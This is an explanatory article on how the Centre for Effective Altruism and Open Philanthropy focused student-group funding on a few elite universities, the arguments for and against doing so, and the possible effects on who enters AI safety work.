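# Effective altruism's focus on elite universities and its effect on who enters AI safety

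## How effective altruism came to favour a short list of universities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its followers donate to charities they judge effective, and many choose their careers on the same grounds. The movement recruits heavily at universities. From 2021 its main support body gave its most intensive help to student groups at a short list of top universities, because it expected their graduates to become unusually influential. It ended that programme in 2022 and began a similar one in 2024. The fields these groups encourage students to enter include AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The choice of campuses may therefore have affected who works in AI safety.

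### The organisations and the student groups

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA conferences and an online forum, and supports local groups around the world. It ended 2025 with 66 core staff and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, according to Zach and Oscar, its chief executive and chief of staff. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA community-building and of AI safety work, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists one grant of about $23.2 million from May 2024 on its grants database page, *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its programme for getting more people to work on dangers of worldwide scale.

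An EA student group is usually a club that students run in their spare time. Its main activity is the introductory fellowship, a discussion course on EA topics that lasts six to eight weeks, with a weekly meeting led by a facilitator, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) *CEA update, Q4 2020*. Students who stay on may get career advice, one-to-one conversations with organisers and trips to EA conferences. CEA judges this work by how many "highly engaged EAs" it produces, meaning people who understand EA principles, reason well and take significant action based on those principles, such as making a career plan.

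The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has wanted the groups to stay open to several causes rather than focus only on AI safety. When it advertised for full-time campus organisers in 2021, it named existential risk, global poverty and factory farming as problems that needed more people. AI falls under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Many people in effective altruism are longtermists, who think that protecting the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do, and they tend to count advanced AI among the gravest threats to it. The advertisement listed technical AI safety first among the jobs CEA hoped talented students would take, before alternative meat research and biosecurity policy. Graduates who go into AI safety are therefore successes by the groups' own standard, as are those who go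 into global health.

### From local grants to a narrower programme

Until 2018 EA groups relied on volunteers. That year the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made its first Community Building Grants, which paid people to organise groups in cities, countries and universities. The grants typically ran from $5,000 to $100,000, and CEA particularly wanted to help groups move from volunteers to full-time paid staff. It did not give universities priority. CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists renewals for groups in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Geneva as well as Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford and Cambridge each got funding for about one and a half full-time posts for a year.

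But CEA was already becoming more selective. In the same 2019 post, it raised the bar for new grants, partly because money was short and partly because its past grants seemed to vary widely in impact. It preferred funding the best opportunities it could find to funding a wider set, and guessed that it would offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants before the end of the year. In August 2020, it closed the programme to new applications so that staff could assess and improve it, but continued to handle renewals and a few urgent cases.

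The turn towards particular universities came out of a wider change of strategy. In *CEA's strategy as of 2021*, published in January 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would put more into groups and "targeting promising populations" than it had before 2018, and less into finding and supporting exceptional individuals. It planned to direct much of the expansion to university groups.

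In practice, CEA's help already leaned towards well-known universities. More than 300 students took an introductory fellowship in the last quarter of 2020, most of them from highly ranked universities, and CEA's contractors ran strategy workshops that quarter for eight group leaders from Stanford, Harvard and Yale. In the following quarter, staff held nearly 100 calls with group leaders, 37 of them with leaders at highly ranked universities, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021). This may partly reflect where active groups happened to exist, but CEA also helped to start a group at Georgetown, which it called one of the most important universities without one.

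### The focus universities

A reader of the Q1 2021 update asked what the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) meant by "highly-ranked university groups" and "focus universities", and whether it was using, say, the top 40 of a published ranking. CEA was not using one, and replied with the names of 16 universities: Harvard, Swarthmore, Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Cambridge, Georgetown, Stanford, Hong Kong, Yale, Princeton, MIT, Caltech, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Penn.

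Other counts are compatible with this one. In the same reply, CEA referred to 19 groups, because some universities had more than one. The reader suggested Harvard and Harvard Law School as an example, and CEA agreed. The figure of 17 universities comes from CEA's announcement, also in 2021, that it was narrowing its salary grants, which lists the same 16 universities plus Brown.

CEA said it chose the universities mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings, to whether a university was in a region with fast-growing global influence, and to the existing EA group's record. The two versions of the criteria differ only in the last item, which is the quality of the group's leaders in the reply to the reader and the quality of the group's current plans in the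 announcement. CEA did not publish the weights or any scores, so outsiders cannot work out why Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college, made the list and some much larger and higher-ranked universities did not.

CEA chose campuses for the general influence of their graduates. Strength in AI was not among its criteria, so any benefit to a technical field would have been incidental. One reader of the announcement proposed adding UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Cornell, citing their places in the Shanghai ranking and their strength in AI. CEA replied that it would look into what their undergraduates had gone on to do, which was the test it already used. None of the four is on the 2024 list either. Carnegie Mellon's absence matters for AI safety because the university is one of the world's leading places to study computer science.

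The same announcement also reduced the number of cities and countries where CEA would pay organisers. CEA chose 16 places, including London, Berlin, New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly because they already had the most highly engaged EAs. By contrast, it chose universities mainly for what their graduates had gone on to do, and most of those graduates had nothing to do with EA.

The announcement changed who could get a salary from CEA. Organisers at focus universities could apply straight away, at undergraduate or graduate level, while groups elsewhere had to apply to another fund. Existing grants ran to the end of their term. CEA described the short list as a pilot and expected to add universities as its staff grew.

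In autumn 2021, CEA replaced the university grants with the Campus Specialist programme. A Campus Specialist was a full-time CEA employee, hired for at least two years to build a group at a focus university into a "Campus Centre" with its own office and staff. Candidates did not need to have studied at one of the listed universities.

### What other universities still received

CEA continued to pay for events, books and websites at groups everywhere, and any organiser could use its online guides, join its messaging network or ask its staff for advice. Groups outside the list lost access to CEA's salary grants, but CEA asked the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grant-maker for projects that support the movement, to consider funding paid organisers at universities and in cities that CEA's programme no longer covered. According to its *May-August 2021* report, the fund had been doing so since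 May, with Buck Shlegeris, one of its managers, leading the assessments. The fund made its own decisions, though it would usually ask CEA for an opinion.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set up the University Groups Accelerator Program to give part-time student organisers extra support in launching groups. The program planned to take on about 20 universities in its first semester and more each semester after that. CEA called this its "medium touch" programme and the focus universities its "high touch" one. Replying to a critic of the strategy, CEA said it was still analysing which of the two produced more highly engaged EAs per full-time staff member. It had therefore concentrated its effort on the focus universities before it knew whether this worked better by its own main measure.

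Students with no group nearby could take the courses online. CEA launched its virtual programmes in the first quarter of 2021. More than 600 people took part, and only 78 of them came from groups at highly ranked universities, so the online courses reached a very different set of people from the campus fellowships of a few months before.

In reply to a comment on the Campus Specialist launch, a manager on the programme said that focus universities got around half of the attention of CEA's groups team and less than half of its grant money. The team did not expect them ever to get everything, and was looking to support more than 200 universities.

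Those figures rebut the charge that CEA ignored everyone else, but they also show how strongly it preferred its focus universities. If 17 universities shared half of the team's attention, and more than 180 others shared the remaining half with all the city and national groups, then the average focus university got at least ten times as much as the average university off the list. This ratio is approximate, since it is based on a rough estimate. The 200 also included some universities that CEA hoped to reach but had not yet, so the gap would be smaller for the groups that did exist.

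### The handover to Open Philanthropy

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stopped its focus university work in 2022, less than a year after launching the Campus Specialist programme. It gave its lack of focus as the main reason. One team had been trying to serve advanced groups at top universities, new student groups, and city and national groups, all with different needs. Organisers at the focus universities also told CEA that they got somewhat more from other organisations than from CEA. CEA worried, too, that it had discouraged others from trying things by seeming to own the field. It said it had not changed its mind about top universities, and called the decision a tactical shift in where the funding came from.

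Open Philanthropy now provided the funding through two fellowships. The University Organizer Fellowship, which was much broader than the other, paid students and non-students to work part-time or full-time running or supporting groups concerned with EA, existential risk, rationality or particular causes. Open Philanthropy stated that organisers at any college or university were eligible, and that they could apply before choosing one. On paper, funding was no longer limited to a short list of universities.

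The Century Fellowship was for a small number of people early in their careers who wanted to work on the long-term future, and CEA saw it as a place for the strongest Campus Specialist applicants. It lasted two years and started at $100,000 a year. The older preference was still visible in Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, which lists leading or supporting student groups "at top universities" among the projects a fellow might take up.

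At about the same time, the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting applications from university groups and referred them to Open Philanthropy and CEA. This simplified things for organisers but left one fewer independent funder to judge which groups deserved money. CEA kept its grants for group expenses and the accelerator, which had supported 32 groups in the previous six months.

Neither fellowship is still open. Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to applications in September 2023, after concluding that shorter grants or grants for specific activities nearly always made more sense. The University Organizer Fellowship ended in two stages.

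Late in 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand EA student groups back to CEA. It said that funding such groups well took a lot of staff effort and that CEA already knew the organisers through its mentoring and retreats. It also stopped paying undergraduates to organise EA or AI safety groups part-time. Student clubs in other fields rarely pay their organisers, and Open Philanthropy did not want students who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their stipends as well. It called the decision difficult and thought the stipends had value.

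EA organisers could apply until 31 December 2024. After that, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said, it would cover group expenses and continue mentoring, but was not yet ready to pay part-time organisers. It had also taken over the salaries of the two full-time university organisers. Three years earlier, CEA had hoped that a dozen campuses would have teams of paid staff by 2024. One organiser replied that a stipend had been the most important thing in letting her start a group, and she feared that leading one would become something only students with money did. CEA said it would look into how common her situation was.

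Open Philanthropy kept supporting AI safety groups for a few more months. On 22 July 2025 it closed the programme and passed most of the groups to Kairos, which supports AI safety groups and had already worked with their student organisers. Open Philanthropy said that its view of student groups had not changed and that Kairos could give them more active help. Kairos said its new Pathfinder Fellowship combined Open Philanthropy's money with the mentoring Kairos already offered. The *University Group Funding* page of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, currently directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos.

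Because of this split, CEA's choice of universities has no formal bearing on student AI safety groups, which can now get money and mentors without going through CEA. In 2021, by contrast, a student at a focus university who wanted to work on AI would quite likely have come across AI safety through a CEA-backed EA group. CEA's choice may still matter informally, since EA and AI safety groups often share a campus and some students.

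### The pilot universities

By the time Open Philanthropy handed EA groups back, CEA had returned to picking universities. In July 2024 it began a more intensive version of its mentoring for 15 organisers at ten pilot universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) sets a target of at least ten groups at top universities working at an exceptional level by June 2027.

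They defined a top university much as the old criteria had, as one where an unusually large share of each year's graduates become prominent leaders, thinkers or donors. All ten universities in the pilot group had been on the 2021 list. The seven that dropped out were Brown, Caltech, Georgetown, LSE, Princeton, Swarthmore and Hong Kong, which had been the only one outside the United States and Britain. The pilot group did not reflect any weight CEA had once given to regions of growing influence.

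Joris, who led the university groups team, estimated that from May to October 2024 the team spent about 20% of its time on the pilot universities and at least 30% on programmes open to groups in general. CEA's main mentoring scheme worked with 189 organisers from 34 countries that year. The pilot's 20% is much less than the half spent in 2021, although the 2021 figure covered a larger team that also looked after cities and countries. Joris also said that CEA felt freer to concentrate now that its general support was well established, and that it planned to share whatever worked in the pilot with other groups.

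After successfully trying out a retreat for the pilot universities, the Centre for Effective Altruism paused its general retreat for university organisers and its summer internship. It asked for suggestions on what else it could drop to make room for these two programmes.

The pilot was still running at the start of 2026. In their review of 2025, Zach and Oscar reported that CEA had revived several groups at pilot universities, including Stanford's. They said that in some areas CEA had prioritised programmes with a high density of talent, such as those at the pilot universities, even though these added relatively few people to its headline numbers. In July 2025 CEA also merged with EA Funds, the parent of the EA Infrastructure Fund, so the fund to which it had sent groups outside its list in 2021 is now part of CEA.

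Coefficient Giving no longer runs a programme for university groups, but it still uses the reasoning behind the list. It has joined The Navigation Fund and Mobius, two other funders of animal advocacy, in asking for proposals to start and support student groups on farm animal welfare at key American universities. The three funders argue that these universities disproportionately produce future leaders in business, government and nonprofits.

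## The case for concentrating on a few universities

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made its fullest case for favouring a few universities when it launched the Campus Specialist programme, partly in the announcement and partly in replies to readers. It argued that some careers do far more good than others, and that the people most likely to have such careers are unusually common at a few universities and, as students, are still choosing their values and their work. It also argued that a student group takes a good deal of effort to run however few people it reaches, and that not many people can run one well. CEA concluded that the best organisers should go where promising students are most common.

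### Why a few recruits could matter so much

Advocates start from the claim that some careers do far more good than others. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing* (2021), a rough estimate of the movement's people and money by a career-advice organisation, suggests that one member in a senior White House post might achieve as much as thousands of others. If so, an organiser who recruits one such person does more good than most people could by working on the problem themselves. Members of the movement call this the multiplier effect. Birnbaum's *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer* (2025) argues that recruiting one more very capable person could double an organiser's own impact. That holds only if the recruit does about as much good as the organiser and would not have taken up such work anyway.

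Claire Zabel had made tens of millions of dollars of grants to build up the EA movement. She told CEA that, from a longtermist perspective, she generally advised strong community-builders to keep recruiting rather than take a well-paid job and donate the earnings, even if they could have given away more than $500,000 a year. CEA published no calculation to support her judgement.

The movement's finances made the advice more plausible. 80,000 Hours estimated that about $46 billion was committed to EA causes in 2021 and that the movement had about 7,400 active members, and concluded that the money had grown faster than the number of people. When donors have more money than good people to spend it, it makes sense to pay a lot for each recruit. More than a third of that money belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. But the imbalance may be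 returning. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025), one of the movement's founders, expected the rising value of AI companies to bring in billions of dollars in new donations. He thought, however, that the movement was becoming limited more by its knowledge of how to use people and money well than by the supply of either.

### Density and the age of students

Unequal careers are a reason to recruit carefully. To decide where to recruit, advocates rely on density, the share of a university's students who meet some standard, such as going on to a very influential career, rather than count, the number who do. Zabel told CEA that top universities might be "the single best overall situation" for EA recruitment. She knew of no other place or time with such a density of extremely gifted and future influential people, together for years, at what seemed to her the critical age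 for taking on new values and career plans.

In the comments on CEA's launch post, a reader defended the focus universities with an example that used made-up numbers. Suppose a third of major prizes go to graduates of the ten best universities, a third to graduates of the next 90, and a third to everyone else. The average university in the top ten then produces nine times as many prizewinners as the average one in the next 90. An organiser who can work at only one campus therefore has a reason to choose one in the top ten.

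However, this illustration compares whole universities, so it mixes density with size. Density matters most when organisers cannot tell in advance which students are promising and have to talk to whoever turns up. If they could pick out the most promising students at a very large university, the number of such students would matter more, and a low average would do little harm.

The other half of Zabel's claim is about age. CEA argued that university is when people think hardest about what they care about, and the last time that most of them seriously consider so many careers. It cited an Open Philanthropy survey of people with promising longtermist careers, who on average had first encountered EA or similar ideas at about college age. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a set of slides for a CEA talk, calls these years a "critical window" in which students are not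 yet locked in and have peers who are asking the same questions. A Princeton organiser writes in *Building a campus EA group in no time* that most students have no mortgage or other sunk costs to keep them from changing direction.

Students at universities not on the list are just as young, so the argument from age supports recruiting students rather than, say, managers in their forties. Only the argument from density favours Harvard over a large state university. The two arguments are easy to confuse because Zabel made both in a single sentence.

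### Why organisers are the scarce resource

Density mattered largely because CEA thought good organisers were too rare to send one to every university. The ideal Campus Specialist was deeply interested in EA ideas, had a record of getting other people excited about ideas, and wanted to start ambitious projects. CEA considered each of these traits fairly common but the combination hard to find. Most focus universities did not yet have a Campus Specialist when the programme launched, and CEA told a critic that adding more universities to the list would therefore make little difference in the short term.

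Each group also needs somebody to advertise it, prepare the discussions, book rooms and find a successor before graduating, however few people attend. One commenter on Birnbaum's post, who had spent about five years organising university groups, found the work mostly unrewarding because so few people came that meetings felt awkward and preparing talks did not seem a good use of time. The commenter thought the usual advice suited American and British universities better than those in mainland Europe, where fewer students had heard of EA and many universities had a weaker tradition of student clubs.

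CEA used Stanford as a cautionary example. In 2015 the EA group there included Zabel and Buck Shlegeris, who later ran the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. In 2016 the group became almost inactive as people graduated and moved away. For several years it had one active member and ran a few events, but nobody made it a priority and nobody new became deeply engaged. CEA concluded that the movement had probably lost several people of Zabel and Shlegeris's calibre. The example shows how easily a group can collapse without an organiser, even at a university full of able students. It is weaker evidence of what a good organiser would have achieved, because CEA based its comparison on an exceptional year at one university.

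Shlegeris went further than Zabel in telling students what to do. In a memo that CEA quoted, he guessed there was an 80% chance that a student at a suitable university who did not hate organising should spend the equivalent of at least one full-time year on it during their degree. CEA's slides contain an almost identical sentence giving the chance as "more than 50%", which suggests that neither number is a precise estimate.

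Shlegeris attached the condition that the group should have fewer than two full-time equivalents already working on it. The slides also list a "saturated" university among the reasons not to become an organiser. Both imply that extra organisers at the same campus eventually achieve less, until the next one would do more good elsewhere, even at a university with a lower density of promising students. The argument for sending a tenth good organiser to Oxford is much weaker than the argument for sending the first. CEA was prepared to go well past two. One of the programme's managers mentioned salaries for a team of ten as a possible use of a campus's budget.

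### CEA's $80 million estimate

CEA estimated that the best Campus Specialists would help create around ten highly engaged EAs a year, each producing $2 million of additional value every year for 40 years. Without discounting, one year of a Specialist's work would be worth $800 million. CEA applied a discount rate of 20%, which makes value in the distant future count for much less than value soon, and arrived at about $80 million.

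CEA did not show its working, but the figure comes out if each year's value counts for 0.8 times as much as the year before, starting with the first. Ten people produce $20 million a year, and the sum is

$20 million × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁴⁰) ≈ $80 million.

The usual way to apply a 20% discount rate is to divide by 1.2 each year instead of multiplying by 0.8. That gives

$20 million × (1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + … + 1/1.2⁴⁰) ≈ $100 million.

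Multiplying by 0.8 is the same as using a discount rate of 25%, so CEA's method was slightly conservative. This choice matters much less than the adjustments CEA left out. CEA said that the true figure was lower because some of the students would have found EA anyway, and that adjusting for this would cut the impact "several-fold". It also acknowledged that people take some time to start their most valuable work. The table below applies these adjustments in turn, assuming that "several-fold" means a cut to a quarter of the original and that the delay is five years.

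| Assumptions | Multiplying by 0.8 each year | Dividing by 1.2 each year |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's inputs | $80 million | $100 million |
| Only a quarter of the effect is additional | $20 million | $25 million |
| Work also starts five years later | $6.6 million | $10 million |
| Each person is also worth $500,000 a year, not $2 million | $1.6 million | $2.5 million |
| Each person is worth only $50,000 a year | $0.16 million | $0.25 million |

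The lower values per person come from 80,000 Hours, which guessed that a year of an active member's work was worth between $50,000 and $500,000, or $1 million to $10 million over a career, and noted that outliers accounted for much of this. CEA could fairly argue that the work of highly engaged graduates of top universities should be worth more than the average member's. However, it based its $2 million on a different 80,000 Hours estimate, for people in the most impactful roles, so its calculation assumes that all ten recruits reach such roles. If one does and the other nine become ordinary members, the total is far smaller.

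Whether the reduced figures still justify the spending depends on which costs are counted. A Campus Specialist in the United States with no work experience started on $66,900 to $80,000, and even $1.6 million is at least 20 times that salary. But CEA was considering much larger sums for some campuses. One group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year, and a programme manager was fairly confident that CEA would fund a Specialist who had a good use for $3 million in 2025. $1.6 million would not cover a budget of that size.

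The number of recruits is the only input that comes close to a measurement. CEA thought that top campuses were then producing around eight to ten highly engaged EAs a year, without adjusting for those who would have become engaged anyway. That figure is for a whole campus, which may have several organisers, whereas the $80 million is attributed to one organiser. The campus figure may also have been a high point. In 2024, Joris and colleagues set eight highly engaged people a year as a target for each pilot group to reach by 2027, and named Stanford in 2020 and Cambridge in 2021 as the standard to match. The $2 million, the 40 years and the discount rate are assumptions, and CEA gave no reason for choosing 20%.

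The discount rate also conflicts with CEA's slides for students, which put the typical peak of a person's impact in their 50s and 60s. At CEA's discount rate, a dollar of good done 30 years from now is worth less than half a cent today, and about 89% of the $80 million comes from the first ten years. If graduates do their best work decades later, $2 million a year is far too much for their twenties, and the discount rate removes nearly all the value they produce afterwards.

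These problems affect the case for student groups in general more than the case for a short list. CEA's calculation contains no figure for any university off the list. Comparing two campuses would mean multiplying, for each one, the number of people an organiser engages, the share of them who would not have become engaged otherwise, and the average value of each additional person. Career length, delay and the discount rate are roughly the same at both campuses, so they cancel out. An organiser who engages ten students at one university, a quarter of whom are additional, gains 2.5 people. An organiser who engages four at another, half of whom are additional, gains two. With these invented numbers, the first campus has a 25% advantage, unless its graduates also go on to do more good. The case for concentrating therefore needs evidence about these differences between campuses, which the $80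 million figure does not provide.

### Whether students would be ready in time for advanced AI

A reader asked CEA about the downsides of becoming a Campus Specialist. CEA replied that if the next five to ten years were likely to be pivotal, for example because very powerful AI was coming soon, the benefits of reaching talented students might not arrive in time. CEA still thought organising could be a good choice for people who expected such AI in 15 to 20 years.

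In a 2023 comment on *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, MacAskill estimated that 18-year-olds would need at least five years before they could contribute meaningfully to AI safety, unless they were truly exceptional. If the crucial period is the next ten years, half of it will have passed by the time they are ready. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that this might be true of technical research but was less true of organising a petition or gathering support for a protest.

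With the same five-year lag, CEA's estimate falls from $80 million to about $26 million. If nothing after the tenth year counts, it falls to about $18 million. That further loss is modest because the discount rate had already removed most of the value of later decades. If nothing after the fifth year counts, the estimate falls to zero. Students who took their first introductory fellowship in 2021 have now had five years, so the cutoff most affects the students groups are recruiting today.

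Advocates have responded to this in different ways since 2025. MacAskill accepted the point about timing. Because AI had progressed much faster than most people expected and recruitment usually takes years to produce results, he thought improving the movement's culture had become more valuable than adding people to it. He still called growth extremely valuable, and he saw a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would take more than ten years. In that case it might well take much longer, and he wanted a movement that could cope with that. On this view, recruiting students is partly a way to prepare for slower progress.

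Birnbaum, who organises the group at the University of Chicago, repeated the $80 million estimate in July 2025, along with CEA's warning that the real figure was lower. He answered the question "What about AI?" by arguing that EA ideas would have been useful for centuries and were unlikely to stop mattering just as AI took off, that AI was not the only problem worth working on, and that AI safety needed people who had entered it for the right reasons. These are reasons to want EA groups to exist, but they do not explain how a first-year student will be ready in time.

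Organisers of AI safety groups have addressed the timing problem more directly. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written in early 2025, advises them to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two to three years. It suggests that students with technical skills who would take longer consider AI governance. It also recommends keeping groups running, because forecasts may be wrong and finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has closed. One reader disagreed about graduate students, arguing that people with little experience had often produced some of the best work in AI safety and that undergraduates would often be the better prospect over two years.

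If the emphasis on graduate students is right, CEA may not have chosen the universities that matter most. A commenter on CEA's launch post doubted that undergraduate talent was so concentrated, but thought that talent tended to concentrate more at graduate level. That would favour a short list of universities with strong technical departments, including some that CEA had passed over, such as Carnegie Mellon.

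Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm have restated the original argument with little change. They founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST) to fund and mentor organisers, and plan to work intensively with just seven universities. They argue that universities have the densest clusters of intellectually lively people, at an age when they are still deciding what to believe, and that the bottleneck is finding organisers with enough judgement, motivation and understanding of EA. They would put at least one full-time organiser at each university on their longer list. Although they agree with the original argument about density, their choice of universities is quite different. The places where they most want to find people include Stanford, Harvard and MIT, but also Michigan, UCLA, Cornell and Toronto, none of which was a focus university.

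### Ability and influence

Zabel spoke of people who were extremely gifted and people who would become very influential. She did not say how much the two groups overlapped, and the case for concentrating on a few universities differs depending on which group is meant.

According to the ability version, students at top universities are more capable, and the most capable people achieve far more than those just below them. The philosopher Richard Chappell defended the second claim in reply to Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist*. He expected the world's top expert in many fields to have vastly more impact than ten people in the top tenth. Pinsent doubted this, suspecting that if aptitude follows a normal curve, people in the top 0.1% generally add little more than those in the top 1%, except in contests such as professional football, where they compete directly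 with each other. Chappell answered that a large number of competent people can make progress on some research problems, while others need a rare insight that only the very best are likely to have. He presumed that funders saw AI safety as the second kind.

In the same discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller offered his own teaching as evidence. About 80 students had taken his course on effective altruism at a large American state university. He judged that only three to five of them could have competed for EA research jobs or done good public outreach, and he thought the main reason was intelligence. But he was estimating intelligence largely from coursework and contributions in class, and Pinsent pointed out that he might have mistaken a taste for EA ideas for general ability. Miller did not think EA should recruit only at elite universities, since large state universities might have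 more very able students in total.

The influence version of the argument is that employers, voters and investors will give students at top universities more power, so changing these students' minds will change more of what happens in the world. This could be true even if the students are no cleverer than others, since their power may come from family money, contacts or the name on the degree. CEA's criteria fit this version better because, apart from Nobel prizes, they mainly concerned graduates' influence and did not include entrance scores.

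Joris defended CEA's choice of pilot universities in 2024 on much the same grounds. He wrote in a personal comment that most of the talented people the movement would want were not at these few institutions, and that poverty or poor education might prevent many such people around the world from ever acting on their altruism. He often felt sad that so few people had such outsized opportunities to shape the world. But he thought that if CEA had a chance to persuade those few to use their outsized resources well, it should take it. He argued only for spending "some of our marginal efforts" on them.

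AI safety needs people in several kinds of roles, and connections help more in some than in others. A well-connected graduate may have an advantage in reaching a senior government post or raising money for a new institute. Those connections are much less useful for finding out why a model behaves deceptively, and a gifted student at an unknown university could do that work equally well if someone taught and hired them. Evidence that able students are widely spread would therefore count heavily against concentrating on a few universities to find technical researchers, but it would leave most of the case for recruiting future officials and donors from them intact.

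## The case for spreading support across more universities

Many critics of the short list share CEA's aim of finding the people who will do the most good, but they doubt that intensive work at 10 or 17 universities is the best way to do it. In *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, Lemien (2022) suggested that if 80% of the support for student groups went to the Ivy League and 20% to everyone else, perhaps the split should be 60% and 40%. At the least, he wrote, someone could start groups at a couple of very large universities and watch them for a few years. He had spent about half an hour on the post and did not know how CEA divided its support.

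### Large public universities and the cost of searching them

Lemien compared the eight Ivy League universities with the eight largest in the top 50 of the *U.S. News* ranking, which include Ohio State, Texas, Florida and Purdue. A group at each Ivy League university could reach about 63,000 undergraduates in total, while a group at each of the larger universities could reach about 287,000. He guessed that the average Harvard student had better test scores and connections than the average Ohio State student. But Ohio State has about 46,000 undergraduates to Harvard's 5,000, and he thought it would have more students in total who were both able enough to contribute and interested in doing so.

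A reader of the Centre for Effective Altruism's launch post who had studied at both Penn State and Princeton similarly argued that the University of Illinois and the University of Texas each had about as many potential recruits as Princeton, though less money and fewer political connections. Many public universities also have an honours college, a selective programme with its own admissions. Penn State's is larger than Swarthmore, which was on CEA's list, and its students have test scores close to Princeton's. Another reader thought honours students might be easier to interest, because banks, consultancies and ambitious clubs compete so hard for students at private universities. By 2017, Goldman Sachs had begun courting students at a public honours college in New York, which its chief executive said it did out of self-interest.

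Marcel D, replying to Lemien, described how hard it was to start and sustain a group at the University of Mississippi, a large public university with about 20,000 undergraduates. He spent five to ten hours a week on it for most of a semester, putting up posters, running a stall, offering free pizza and speaking to classes with 150 to 200 students in all. He still could not find a co-organiser or keep enough people coming into the second semester. He had heard stories of Ivy League students who joined happily with little encouragement. He acknowledged that he might have been a poor organiser, that the pandemic arrived in the group's second semester, and that he had not known about introductory fellowships or retreats.

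He suspected that the share of students inclined towards EA was five to 20 times higher at prestigious universities than at most middling ones, which would cancel out a fivefold difference in size. He also argued that an organiser at a university five times as big would not reach five times as many students, because fraternities, sororities and other clubs compete for students' attention and one person can only get to know so many people.

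The first point is a guess from one campus, and Marcel D agreed that some universities with more than 30,000 undergraduates were probably good places to organise. The second is harder for Lemien to answer, because an organiser who can meet 200 students a year still has to find the right 200, however many suitable students Ohio State has.

Several people thought groups could manage this. In the comments on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, a 2022 post about admissions to American universities, one reader pointed out that a group does not meet students at random, since its ideas attract some people much more than others. Another was willing to bet that students who finish an introductory fellowship have higher test scores than others on the same campus, especially at big universities where scores vary widely.

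*We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups*, a critique by four community builders, argues that groups are better at finding students who agree with EA than students who would be good at the work. Attending events and doing the reading show commitment but are weak evidence of skill. This matters more at a large public university such as Ohio State, where the group would have to do much of the screening for ability that Princeton's admissions office has already done. Recruiting through the honours college would leave that screening to the university, and two readers of CEA's launch post recommended it. One suggested starting with universities such as Florida and Minnesota, whose honours programmes attract many National Merit scholars.

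### Scarce organisers and falling returns

When people called for a longer list of universities, CEA replied that it lacked organisers even for those already on it. An organiser who had started a group in Chile with CEA's help, and later joined CEA's groups team, saw the same shortage as a reason to keep supporting other universities. In this organiser's view, top universities are a good place to find strong members, but each campus has few people who can run a group well, and once they are busy, more money and mentoring add little.

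The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could in principle have moved organisers to campuses that lacked them, but its launch post gave a reason to leave them where they were. People who work at the university they attended know its culture, which professors are friendly to EA and which other clubs would make good partners. One reader added that many good candidates would be unable or unwilling to move to Britain or the United States. Another proposed that CEA hire Specialists case by case for universities not on its list, choosing the organiser before the campus.

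The histories of individual groups support giving organisers this much weight. In 2019, the one real organiser of Stanford's group began putting serious time into finding successors, and the group came out of a long slump. Within a year it was one of the largest EA groups anywhere, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*. EA Purdue, at one of Lemien's eight large universities, grew from four regular members to between 15 and 20 in a semester, which it attributed to a bigger organising team and a better strategy. *Building a campus EA group in no time* describes how organisers at Princeton, which is not a pilot university, revived a faltering group and soon had 150 students in a summer course and a dozen members spending the summer at organisations they considered high-impact. In each case the organising changed while the university stayed the same. This suggests that an excellent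 organiser at Purdue will do more than a mediocre one at Stanford, though it does not show that Purdue is as good a place for a talented organiser as Stanford.

Readers of the launch post also worried about how much money would go to each campus. A reader from One for the World, a student giving organisation, estimated that CEA might spend between $17 million and $54 million a year at 17 universities, and feared that this would dwarf every other EA organisation on campus for the sake of an untested approach. Another asked whether millions of dollars at one university could do more good than building groups in ten countries. CEA replied that it was already supporting groups in ten countries, and that the fair comparison was with the least valuable thing the movement would otherwise fund. This is a good answer when money is plentiful, but the second reader's comparison is the right one when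 the budget is fixed.

Between 2022 and 2024, Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship gave about $5.9 million to organisers at around 100 universities and cities. The universities included Arizona, Utah, Louisiana State, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, the National University of Singapore, IIT Delhi, and others in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Chile and Colombia. The same amount would have funded a single campus for about two years at the $3 million a year that CEA had been prepared to consider.

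The most recent figures give mixed evidence on falling returns. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups in the pilot programme had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, up from 36 the year before. Other groups that CEA supported had about 275, up from about 200. So more than three-quarters of the highly engaged members were outside the pilot, but the pilot groups were growing much faster. Some of the pilot groups were recovering from a low point, which makes fast growth easier.

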